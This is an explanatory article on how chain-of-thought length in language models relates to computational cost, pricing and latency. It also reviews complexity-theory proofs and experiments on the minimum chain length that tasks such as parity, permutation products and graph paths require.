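# Chain-of-thought length and the cost of reaching a target accuracy in language models

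## What a chain of thought is and how its cost is counted

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. In an example from *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 and works through Euclid's algorithm before it replies: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. Each division after the first uses numbers from the one before it. Such text often makes the answer more accurate, but all of it adds computation, expense and waiting time.

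Chain-of-thought reasoning spread after 2022, when a Google team showed that models could solve problems that had seemed beyond them if prompted to work step by step, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*. Developers then began training models to reason this way. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, lengthened the chains of DeepSeek-R1 and similar "reasoning models". Users can no longer turn reasoning off on some of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

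### The forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention collects information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms the result at each position. Both operations depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

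To write more than one token, the model repeats the procedure on a longer text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define this exactly. If f is the function that takes a text to its next token, and x is the input, then f⁰(x) = x and

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means that the new token joins the end of the text. They write t(n) for the number of such rounds that a model may take on an input of length n, and treat it as a resource like time or memory.

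Within one pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer for more work only as a written token, which enters there when the next pass begins. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) broke the calculation inside Google's Gemma 3 models into simple operations on at most two numbers each, and bounded the length of the longest sequence in which every operation has to wait for the one before. For the version with 27 billion parameters, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations to a bound of more than 11,000, so the extra computation that a longer question allows is almost all parallel.

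A model generates a chain of 1,000 tokens in 1,000 successive passes. A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carries less than 16 bits from one pass to the next, which is one reason a model has to write out its intermediate results. Later passes can also use what earlier passes computed, but each layer takes input only from the layer below it.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the depth of a forward pass in models with downloadable parameters mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, and that the additional serial computation came from longer reasoning. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

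Written tokens can store intermediate results. To count the ones in the bit string 10110110, for example, a model can write the running count after each bit: 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5. Each pass needs only the previous count and the next bit to produce the next number, even for a string of eight thousand bits. A longer string therefore requires a longer chain but hardly increases the serial work inside each pass.

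Counting has a shortcut. Adding the eight bits in pairs gives 1, 2, 1, 1, adding those in pairs gives 3 and 2, and adding those gives 5, which takes three rounds instead of eight. Attention can also average over all the bits at once. The example therefore shows how a chain works but does not prove that counting needs one. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or depth needed to solve them, gives reasons to think that some other tasks have no such shortcut.

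### Tokens, steps and passes

The length of a chain can mean its number of tokens, logical steps, or passes that must run one after another. A model that writes only the eight counts takes eight steps in eight tokens. If it writes a ten-token sentence for every bit, the same eight steps take 80 tokens. Training can also combine steps, so that the model adds two bits in one pass and writes only every second count. Sheffield and colleagues discuss work of this kind and point out that the model makes better use of its existing layers, without the pass becoming any deeper. A token count alone is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a solution took, especially when comparing models that write in different styles.

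When a standard model writes a single chain, the number of tokens equals the number of forward passes, because each pass produces one token. Ten chains of 1,000 tokens generated in parallel total 10,000 tokens but take only 1,000 sequential passes. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back into the bottom layer in place of a token, so each round adds serial computation without adding any text.

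Whatever the unit, a statement about length may concern any of three quantities:

- The **minimum length** is the shortest chain with which a given kind of model can solve a problem or reach a target accuracy. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a bound on it without running a model at all.
- The **optimal length** is the one at which accuracy is highest. It depends on the errors that a particular model makes, so finding it takes either measurement or a mathematical model of those errors.
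- The **native length** is what a model writes when nothing limits or instructs it.

Native length is the easiest to observe. Claude models set it separately for each request, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* includes a sample usage record in which 312 of 348 output tokens went to reasoning. Researchers who study these models have to rely on such records because Anthropic shows users at most a summary of the chain. But a model that writes 312 tokens may have needed only 50, or may have done better with 600. Even if models write more on larger problems, those problems may not require more tokens.

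### The arithmetic of a chain

Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. The larger model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion for each token, which makes about 98 billion operations per written token, not counting attention.

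Attention costs more as the text grows, because every new token has to consult all the earlier ones. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts this at four operations for each layer, each unit of the attention mechanism's width and each token of context. The first token of a chain looks back over the n tokens of the input, and the last looks back over nearly n + L. Over the whole chain that comes to about nL + L²/2 look-backs. For a model with P active parameters, K layers and width W, the cost of writing L tokens after an n-token input is then roughly

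C(n, L) ≈ 2PL + 4KW(nL + L²/2).

Reading the input costs another 2Pn + 2KWn² operations, the same for a short chain as for a long one.

The parameter part, 2PL, and the attention part are equal when the average look-back, n + L/2, reaches P/(2KW). In a common dense design, where every token uses all the parameters, each layer has about 16W² parameters, so the threshold is eight times the width. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same multiple. For a model of width 8,000, the threshold is about 64,000 tokens. If that model receives a question of 1,000 tokens, attention adds about 9% to the parameter part with a chain of 10,000 tokens and 80% with a chain of 100,000. With a chain of a million tokens, attention takes almost eight times as much arithmetic as the parameter part. The total arithmetic of a large dense model is therefore close to proportional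 to chain length up to some tens of thousands of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) could leave attention out of its compute estimates because its models were wide and their contexts short.

Attention overtakes the rest of the computation sooner in a mixture of experts, which has few active parameters for its layers and width. Newer designs raise the threshold by compressing the record of earlier tokens or using only part of it. DeepSeek-AI regards the quadratic growth of attention as the main obstacle to longer reasoning. At a context of one million tokens, its new model needs 27% of the operations per token that its previous model needed, even though it activates more parameters. The formula above considerably overstates the attention computation for such a design.

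### Computation, price and waiting time

Providers charge by the token rather than by the operation. OpenAI charges a fixed rate per token for each of input, cached input and output. A higher effort setting makes the model reason more, which generally changes the number of tokens but not the rates. Anthropic bills reasoning as output, including reasoning the user never sees.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Consider a question of 1,000 tokens, a chain of 10,000 and an answer of 500:

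| Part | Tokens | Rate per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1,000 | $8 | $0.008 |
| Chain of thought | 10,000 | $40 | $0.400 |
| Answer | 500 | $40 | $0.020 |
| Total | 11,500 | | $0.428 |

The chain makes up 93% of the bill. A chain ten times as long would cost ten times as much, $4, but the computation needed to generate it in the dense model of width 8,000 would grow about sixteenfold. Some price lists do account for the added burden of long texts, but only with a single increase. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the usual input rate and 1.5 times the usual output rate for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens.

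Waiting time depends on the passes that have to run one after another. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard distinction from parallel computing between work, the total number of operations, and depth, the longest sequence of operations that cannot overlap. Adding processors can spread the work but cannot reduce the depth. A model can read its whole input in one pass because all the tokens are already there, but it has to write its chain one token at a time. Besta and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck of the writing stage in training reasoning models. Ten chains written in parallel require about ten times as much work as one but, given enough hardware, take about as long.

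The time a single pass takes depends mostly on how quickly the chips can move data. For each token, they must fetch parameters and the stored record of the earlier text from memory and exchange partial results at every layer. Erdil's simplified calculation for short texts on Nvidia's H100 chips gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters. At that speed, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 43 seconds. In the same calculation, the minimum time per token for large models grows in proportion to the number of layers but only as the two-thirds power of the width, so a deep model is slower than a wide one with the same number of parameters.

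Users can also pay more for faster output. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. The same chain then costs $0.80 instead of $0.40, though its length is unchanged.

### The least cost of a target accuracy

Let e(n, L) be the share of wrong answers that a model gives on problems of size n when its chain is L tokens long. The least cost of bringing the error down to a level ε with one chain is

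C*(n, ε) = min { C(n, L) : e(n, L) ≤ ε },

where C may stand for operations, dollars or seconds. For the bit string, the size of the problem and the length of the input coincide. They need not: one number can specify a very large puzzle, and then the n in the attention part stays small while the problem grows.

Since C rises with L, the shortest chain that meets the target minimizes C. The cost of meeting the target therefore depends on how that minimum length grows as n increases and ε shrinks. Quanta Magazine notes that adding two 20-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes twice as many steps as adding two 10-digit numbers. If the minimum length grows in proportion to n in this way, the parameter part of the cost grows like n and the attention part like n². If the minimum length grows like n², the attention part grows like n⁴.

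The error may not keep falling as the chain gets longer. If e(n, L) falls at first and then rises, the optimal length is the one that minimizes it, and a single chain of any length from that model cannot reach a target error below that minimum. Reaching such a target requires combining the answers of several chains or using a better model.

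## Proofs that some problems need a chain that grows with the input

Proofs about the limits of a single forward pass rely on the model's fixed number of layers. They compare the model with a logic circuit, a network of simple gates without loops. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output.

### Why one pass is a shallow circuit

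TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, with no limit on the number of inputs a gate may read. Constant depth means that the longest path from input to output does not grow with the input length n, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets the circuit count. These circuits can add n numbers, multiply, divide and sort.

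A transformer layer does much the same things. Attention multiplies numbers, adds them up over the earlier positions and divides by a total, and the feedforward network multiplies and adds at each position, so each layer corresponds to a fixed number of circuit levels. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on their earlier proof that one pass stays inside TC0 if the model stores each number in about log n bits, just enough to count n positions. Gemma 3's serial depth grew slightly with the length of the text only because the depth count allowed two numbers per operation. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain inside TC0.

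Several other classes include it. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. L contains those that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and NL contains those it could solve with the same memory if it guessed correctly whenever it had a choice. P contains everything a computer can solve in polynomial time. Each class includes the ones before it, and most theorists think each is strictly larger.

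### What each length of chain adds

In these proofs a step is one written token. Merrill and Sabharwal asked what a model can solve when the number of steps may grow with n at a given rate:

| Tokens in the chain | Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot simulate every finite automaton | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Proportional to log n | Cannot decide whether a directed graph has a path between two points | L ≠ NL |
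| Proportional to n | Can simulate every finite automaton | None for the ability, TC0 ≠ NC1 for the gain over no chain |
| Polynomial in n | Can solve exactly the problems in P | None |

A logarithmic chain adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which it would help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With a vocabulary of two tokens and an input of 1,024, there are only 1,024 possible chains of log₂ 1,024 = 10 tokens. A circuit can check them all in parallel and select the one in which every token is what the model would have written. The number of possible chains stays polynomial for any fixed vocabulary and any constant multiple of log n, so in their formal model, transformers with such chains can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain for the hardest problems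 in NC1 has to grow faster than log n.

A chain whose length grows linearly with the input is enough to simulate a finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The model writes the current state as a token. In the next pass, attention retrieves the next input symbol, and the feedforward network looks up the state that follows. An input of n symbols takes n + 1 tokens.

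Merrill and Sabharwal extend the method to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token records what the machine changed on its tape in one step, and attention finds the latest change at the place the machine is reading. A computation of t steps then takes t tokens, plus the tokens of the output. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n, and the simulation takes roughly n² + t² steps. Transformers with chains of polynomial length therefore solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve in polynomial time. Simulating a Turing machine can use more tokens than a problem needs. For finding a path in a directed graph, it gives a chain of about n² tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer may be enough.

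The constructions use an idealized form of attention and a small change to how transformers rescale their numbers. They show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. The limits on what a model can compute, by contrast, apply however it is trained.

### Inherently serial problems

Li and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if constant-depth circuits cannot solve it. They proved that a model can evaluate any circuit of T gates with a chain of about T tokens, each giving the output of one gate. At each step, attention retrieves the gate's two inputs and the feedforward network computes its output. The model writes that output as a token, so later steps can read it as an input and don't need extra layers to recompute it.

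*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses a task in which the input lists, in any order, the links that join 2n items into two separate rows. The model has to find the last item in the row that contains a given one. It can do this by writing a chain that follows the links from one item to the next until it reaches the end. A model without a chain cannot solve the task at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

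Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which can be computed in parallel. The other three were serial tasks, namely composing permutations of five objects, repeated squaring modulo a prime, and evaluating random circuits. To make the comparison fairer, they trained some of the models without a chain to predict the intermediate results at the input positions. This gave those models the same information but no way to write it down and reuse it. The models with a chain still did better on all three serial tasks, by a wide margin when the models had few layers. On the permutations, accuracy without a chain was mostly about 20%, the rate for guessing one of five numbers.

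### How much rests on conjecture

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Confidence in such assumptions is some evidence for them, but results from 2026 are a reason not to treat them as settled. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes an OpenAI release of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, including one showing that randomness doesn't let algorithms with logarithmic memory solve more problems. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI confirmed one famous conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, soon after refuting another, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. P versus NP itself was still open in late November.

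Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved without relying on a conjecture that for any reasonable length r(n) of at least n, chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) solve strictly more problems than chains of length r(n), for every ε > 0. For example, chains of n^1.01 tokens can solve some problem that chains of n tokens cannot. The proof builds on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Translating directly between transformers and Turing machines separates only t(n) from t(n)⁹, because each translation loses efficiency. Le and colleagues close most of that gap by padding the input with meaningless symbols, which makes the same chain shorter relative to its input. If a slightly longer chain never helped, repeating this argument would show that a much longer one never helped either,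 which contradicts the separation between t(n) and t(n)⁹.

A model without a chain can do no more than one with a linear chain, so some problems in P certainly require a chain. But the proof does not identify a familiar example, and the method does not work for chains shorter than the input.

Lower numerical precision gives another unconditional result. If the model stores every number in a fixed number of bits, one pass falls inside AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but a chain that grows linearly with the input can track this easily. Li and colleagues argue that fixed precision is closer to practice because the 16-bit format in Llama 2 has no number between 256 and 258, so the model cannot average evenly over 257 tokens.

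### From exact solution to accuracy

A circuit fails to solve a problem in the sense of these proofs if it gets one input wrong, even if it is right on all the others. A buyer with a target accuracy of 95% would not mind. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore ask how often a shallow circuit can be right. For inputs x drawn at random and correct answers y(x), they define the ceiling of a task as

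ceiling(n; d, s) = the highest Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ.

The circuits have the gates of TC0 and may use random numbers. The definition fixes d and s in advance because, at any single input length, a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table. He and colleagues then distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is **inherently serial** if no shallow circuit gets every input right. The ceiling may still approach 1.
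- It is **average-case serial** if the ceiling stays below 1 by a fixed margin on all sufficiently long inputs.
- It is **maximally serial** if the ceiling falls to the rate for guessing.

Their main example is the group A5, the 60 ways to rearrange five objects with an even number of swaps. Two of these moves, applied to the letters ABCDE, are p, which puts the first letter in third place, and q, which puts the third letter last. The sequence p, q, p, p gives BCADE, BCDEA, CDBEA and DBCEA. A chain can write these arrangements one by one, using only the previous arrangement and the next move.

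Order matters here, unlike when counting bits. Doing p and then q gives BCDEA, but doing q and then p gives BDAEC, so counting how often each move occurs is not enough. Combining neighbouring moves in pairs still works, as it did for the bits, and takes seven rounds for 128 moves. However, the number of rounds grows with log n, while the number of layers is fixed.

If TC0 ≠ NC1, a shallow circuit can do no better on long random sequences from A5 than guessing, which is right 1/60 of the time. He and colleagues need a slightly stronger form of the conjecture for this to hold at every large length. The proof builds on work by Miles and Viola from 2013. It randomizes a given sequence by inserting a random rearrangement and its inverse between neighbouring moves, which changes the product in a known way. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random sequences, it could be run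 in parallel on many randomized copies of any sequence, and the pattern of its answers would give the correct product.

Small changes to the task raise the accuracy ceiling. If the task uses all 120 rearrangements of five objects, the group S5, a circuit can rule out half the answers by counting the odd moves, so the ceiling is 1/60 rather than 1/120. If nearly all sequences from A5 contain at most three moves that change anything, a circuit can find and combine those moves, so the ceiling is close to 1 even though the task remains inherently serial.

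### Necessity, depth and locality

He and colleagues derive three theorems from one fact. If a procedure runs a model a constant number of times, the circuits for the passes stack into one deeper circuit, still of constant depth. The procedure therefore cannot be more accurate than the best circuit of that depth and size.

The necessity theorem concerns what happens when someone replaces a model's finished chain with text that does not depend on that chain, such as dots or a copy of the question. The passes that wrote the original chain then no longer affect the answer, which depends only on one shallow step that produces the replacement and one pass that reads it. Accuracy therefore drops to the ceiling or below.

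For the depth theorem, suppose that a shallow procedure could write chains resembling the model's own, and let η be the average distance between the two distributions of chains, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Swapping in the imitations changes accuracy by at most η, and the necessity theorem limits the accuracy after the swap. Hence

accuracy of the model − ceiling ≤ η.

A model that is right 95% of the time on long sequences from A5 must write chains at a distance of at least 0.93 from anything a shallow procedure can produce. The tokens in these chains must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the sequence length n.

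The locality theorem follows because the model reads its answer off the finished chain in one pass. Given the finished chain, a shallow circuit can also find the answer, so all the serial work happens in the chain. None of the theorems requires the chain to be readable or to describe the model's reasoning accurately.

### Small transformers on the product task

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch to multiply sequences of elements from A5 and other groups. Four-layer models that learned to write every intermediate product reached 1.000 accuracy at all lengths from 8 to 128. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a template lowered accuracy to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the 0.0167 expected from guessing. After further training by reinforcement learning at length 32, models scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and at most 0.019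 without them.

Without a chain, models could handle only inputs up to a certain length, which increased with their number of layers. The researchers trained these models to output the running product at every position and measured how far into a sequence they could follow it. Models with two layers managed about 8 elements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. A deeper model can therefore handle longer inputs in one pass, and the theorems do not give the length at which a particular model will fail.

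In another test, the chain contained only every second product, every fourth, and so on, and accuracy stayed at the guessing rate for all the shortened chains. He and colleagues take this to show that a chain helps only if it grows with the input, but the result goes well beyond what the theorem proves. A chain with half the products also grows with the input, and combining two elements in one pass should be easy for a four-layer model that can follow 30. The failure more likely comes from the training, which gave these models fewer intermediate targets.

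The control tasks are a reason for similar caution. Two other groups with 60 elements have a ceiling of 1, yet models that had learned to use a chain on them also did no better than guessing without it. The same happened when the task was deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even, which 15 of 18 models could do without a chain after suitable training. A drop in accuracy without the chain therefore shows that the tested model relied on it, but only a low ceiling shows that every model would need one.

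### Reasoning models without their chains

The researchers also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a version of the task written in words. Each prompt described an object, its starting orientation and a series of rotations, with a table of what each rotation does. The model had to identify the final orientation from 60 possibilities. There were 200 problems for each number of rotations, and chains could run to 2,048 tokens. The largest model scored 0.62 with four rotations, 0.29 with eight and 0.04 with sixteen. With filler in place of the chain, or no chain, no model scored above 0.030.

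He and colleagues connect the decline at greater lengths with the depth theorem. But the largest model declined just as steeply on a control group with a ceiling of 1, from 0.60 to 0.01, so the token limit or plain errors may explain it. They had expected filler to do little harm on the controls, but it did as much harm there as on A5. The models worked through the moves one at a time whether or not a shortcut existed. The models also needed far more text than the small transformers. A chain began to help only at 512 tokens, or 128 for each rotation in a four-rotation problem.

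The team tested three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-32B on mathematics problems. They let each model finish its chain, edited the chain, and then made the model answer immediately. Filler reduced accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 0.52 to 0.60. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition, and by 0.69 on the 2025 problems.

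Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045. This doesn't show that the order of reasoning is unimportant, because the sentences were shuffled after the model had finished reasoning. One of them already stated the answer, and the model can find it in one pass wherever it appears. Cutting the chain short supports this explanation. With the first 25, 50 and 75% of its chain, Qwen3-32B scored 0.133, 0.333 and 0.600 on AIME 2024, and the kept part already contained the answer for 0.158, 0.383 and 0.683 of the problems. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain, although the answer survived in 33 to 45% of cases.

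### Filler tokens, loops and hidden states

The extra computation in a chain of thought might matter more than the words, since models improve on some tasks when they write dots or "pause" tokens before answering. The necessity theorem is consistent with this improvement if the task has a parallel solution. The dots are the same whatever the model computes, so it can process them all in one pass. This lets it do more computation in parallel but not more sequential steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0, so this filler doesn't let it solve problems outside that class.

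A looped transformer can gain depth without writing out a chain, by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes how, with enough filler for workspace, about log n rounds reach TC1, a class that contains NC1 and therefore the product task on A5. A chain with one token per element takes far more steps.

The theorems of He and colleagues also cover latent reasoning. A fixed number of hidden-state rounds does not remove the limit on what the model can compute, and neither does a fixed number of revisions in a diffusion model, which drafts a whole text and refines it. A hidden state can carry much more information than a token, so fewer rounds may be enough, but the number of rounds must still grow with n on a serial task.

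### How fast, and on which tasks

He and colleagues conjecture that solving A5 reliably takes a chain of at least on the order of n/log n tokens, but they could not prove this for ordinary attention. Linear lower bounds exist for more restricted models.

For ordinary mathematics, the highest accuracy a model can reach in one pass is unknown. The best of the four models kept an accuracy of 0.33 on MATH-500 without its chain, so one pass can achieve at least that much, and a model with other training might achieve more. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that chains helped three models on mathematics but hardly at all on the question sets MMLU and ARC. It explains the difference by assigning mathematics to the hardest problems in P and the two question sets to TC0. The results fit the theory, but these labels are loose, because complexity classes describe problems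 whose inputs can grow without limit, and a benchmark is a fixed list of questions that a large enough circuit could memorize.

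## Proofs of a minimum chain length, and tests of them

An upper bound on the minimum chain length is a length that is enough to solve the problem, and a lower bound is a length below which every chain fails. One working method is enough to prove an upper bound. For example, keeping a running count of the ones in n bits takes n tokens, so n tokens are enough to count them. A lower bound is harder to prove because the proof has to rule out every possible chain, including chains that follow a method nobody has thought of.

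A length is O(n) if it is at most some constant times n for all large n, and Ω(n) if it is at least some positive constant times n for all large n. The constant can be any positive number, so a chain of 1,000n tokens is O(n) and a chain of n/1,000 tokens is Ω(n). The notation therefore describes how the length grows with n but doesn't give the number of tokens a particular problem takes.

### Bounds from Turing machines

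Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine gives an upper bound on chain length for any problem that has an algorithm. Simulating the model on an ordinary computer gives a lower bound. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, assume that one forward pass over n tokens takes on the order of n² operations. A computer could then reproduce a chain of T tokens in roughly T × n² operations, provided the chain is no longer than the input. If every algorithm for a problem needs time t(n), the chain must therefore have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. NP-hard problems, for instance, have no chains of polynomial length unless P = NP.

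For most problems this method gives nothing useful. Proving a linear lower bound on chain length would require proving that every algorithm for the problem takes at least n³ time, and researchers have hardly ever proved a bound above n for a specific problem in P. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a related obstacle in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. Because chains can simulate Turing machines efficiently, a proof that some problem needs a chain of length n² would also prove that Turing machines need more than linear time for it. Such proofs have been extremely hard to find, even for NP-complete problems. Both teams therefore aimed for roughly linear bounds, which they proved for simplified models of a transformer.

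### Attention to one position at a time

Each of the attention heads in a transformer layer normally takes a weighted average over all earlier positions. Amiri and colleagues study hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. They keep the number of layers and heads constant, but they let the width and the parameters change with the input length and put no limit on the chain's vocabulary. This flexibility makes a lower bound on chain length stronger, because the bound covers more models.

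A head that reads only one position can still compute a function that depends on every bit. To decide whether all n bits are ones, it can give zeros the highest score, so that it reads a one only when there are no zeros. A single head solves this problem without a chain, so counting the positions the model reads is not enough to prove a minimum chain length.

The main theorem applies to any problem that a hard-attention transformer can solve with a chain that grows more slowly than the input length n. Choose any share of the input symbols, however small, such as 1%. For long enough inputs, there is a way to fix that share of the symbols so that the answer is the same whatever the others are.

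The proof first uses a result that Hahn, one of the team, published in 2020. By fixing a small share of the symbols, it makes everything that the model computes at an input position depend on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with n. The proof then goes through the chain token by token. For each head, it finds the position that could reach the highest score and fixes the symbols, at most c of them, that make it do so. The head then reads that position whatever the other symbols are. With L layers of H heads each, a chain of M tokens uses up at most

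c · L · H · M

symbols. If M grows more slowly than n, this is eventually a negligible share of the input. But every token in the chain is now settled, including the answer.

The theorem does not require a chain for checking whether all bits are ones, because a single zero determines the answer. For parity, the question of whether the number of ones is odd, the answer can still change as long as one bit is not fixed. Every chain for parity therefore has length Ω(n), and O(n) is enough because a chain can write the parity after each bit. The argument also covers majority, the question of whether a string has more ones than zeros, because fixing fewer than half the bits never determines the answer.

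The constant in this bound is tiny. For binary inputs, each layer replaces c by c × (2ᶜkH + 1), where k is a positive whole number and c starts at 1. Even if k and H are both 1, c is 3 after one layer, 27 after two and about 3.6 billion after three. The proof shows that the chain must eventually grow in proportion to the input, but it rules out almost no practical chain for inputs of realistic length.

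### Arithmetic, medians and graphs

Amiri and colleagues apply the theorem to several problems and give a chain for each that comes close to the bound:

| Problem | Lower bound | A chain that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | Ω(n) | O(n), the parity after each bit |
| Middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers | Ω(n) | O(n log n), a fast method that finds the whole product |
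| Median of n numbers | Ω(n) | O(n), the smaller half of the numbers in order |
| Path between two points in a directed graph with E edges and V points | Ω(E log V) | O(E log V), a search outward from the starting point |

The last bound is also linear in the input, because writing E edges in binary takes about E log V bits. Schoolbook multiplication takes about n² steps, so the best chain uses a faster algorithm based on the Fourier transform. Adding two numbers needs no chain, but the middle digit of a product is hard to compute because it depends on the parity of many products of single digits.

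The bound for graphs follows from the bound for parity. Any bit string can be turned into a graph with two points, "even" and "odd", before the first bit and after each bit. A zero links even to even and odd to odd, while a one links even to odd and odd to even. A path leads from the first even point to the last even point exactly when the string contains an even number of ones. A model that could find paths with a short chain could therefore also compute parity with one.

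A regular language, which is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognize, requires either no chain or one that grows linearly with input length. If the language is in AC0, a hard-attention transformer can recognize it in one pass. If it is not, recognizing it involves counting modulo some number, so the argument that parity needs a linear chain applies.

### Chains with missing steps

The team trained its small transformers with ordinary attention because there is no efficient way to train hard attention. For parity, they used two-layer models on strings of up to 500 bits and trained a separate model for each combination of input length and chain length. Some chains contained only every k-th running parity. Averaged over three runs, the models succeeded as long as k was at most about 3, so a 300-bit string needed a chain of about 100 tokens. Filler dots helped much less, even when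 they far outnumbered the bits.

A chain with a third of the steps still grows linearly, so this result fits the theorem. But the theorem does not set a limit of 3 bits per token, and a deeper or better-trained model might handle more. The result also makes it more likely that training caused the failure of He and colleagues' transformers when every second product was missing, although parity is a simpler task than theirs.

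Results on the other tasks were similar. With a chain based on the fast method, small transformers multiplied binary numbers of 8 to 16 digits with at least 99.8% accuracy, but without a chain they did badly on the middle digits. For medians of up to 99 numbers, the full chain always worked, but leaving out every second number sometimes caused failure. On random graphs with up to 35 points, models were nearly perfect with a chain but performed at chance without one, except on the smallest graphs.

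Amiri and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, two reasoning models that are now long out of date. They asked the models to find by hand the parity of 10 to 70 bits, the product of numbers with three to nine digits, and the median of a list. Among correct answers, chain length grew at least linearly with input size on all three tasks. DeepSeek-R1 found parity by copying out every bit to count the ones, and it multiplied by the schoolbook method.

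Neither model produced a much shorter chain, which is weak evidence that the theory holds in practice. These are native lengths, so shorter chains might also have worked. The instruction to work by hand may have made the chains longer.

### Limits on the flow of information

The other simplified model limits how much information can reach the position where the model writes its next token. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, introduced it as the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Cut the text at any point into a prefix and a suffix. Information about the prefix can reach the suffix in two ways:

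- A summary of a bits, which the model computes from the prefix without knowing what follows. The number a is the prefix bandwidth.
- Up to b individual tokens of the prefix, which attention selects after taking the suffix into account. The number b is the attention bandwidth.

Each side of the cut has unlimited computing power, but the method has to work wherever the cut falls. A problem is BAPO-easy if constant values of a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

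For parity, the summary needs only one bit, which records whether the prefix has an odd number of ones. If the cut divides 10110110 into 10110 and 110, the prefix has an odd number of ones and the suffix has two more, so the total is odd. For majority, the summary has to contain the surplus of ones over zeros, which takes about log₂ n bits. Schnabel and colleagues proved that a constant number of bits is not enough for majority, even if the number of tokens that attention can select grows like n^0.9. A TC0 circuit, however, can compute majority with a single gate.

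Tomlinson and colleagues extended the BAPO model to chains of thought. Each token comes from a step with constant bandwidths, and the vocabulary can be at most a constant factor larger than the input's, because otherwise a single token could encode a count of any size. They then asked how many tokens BAPO-hard problems require.

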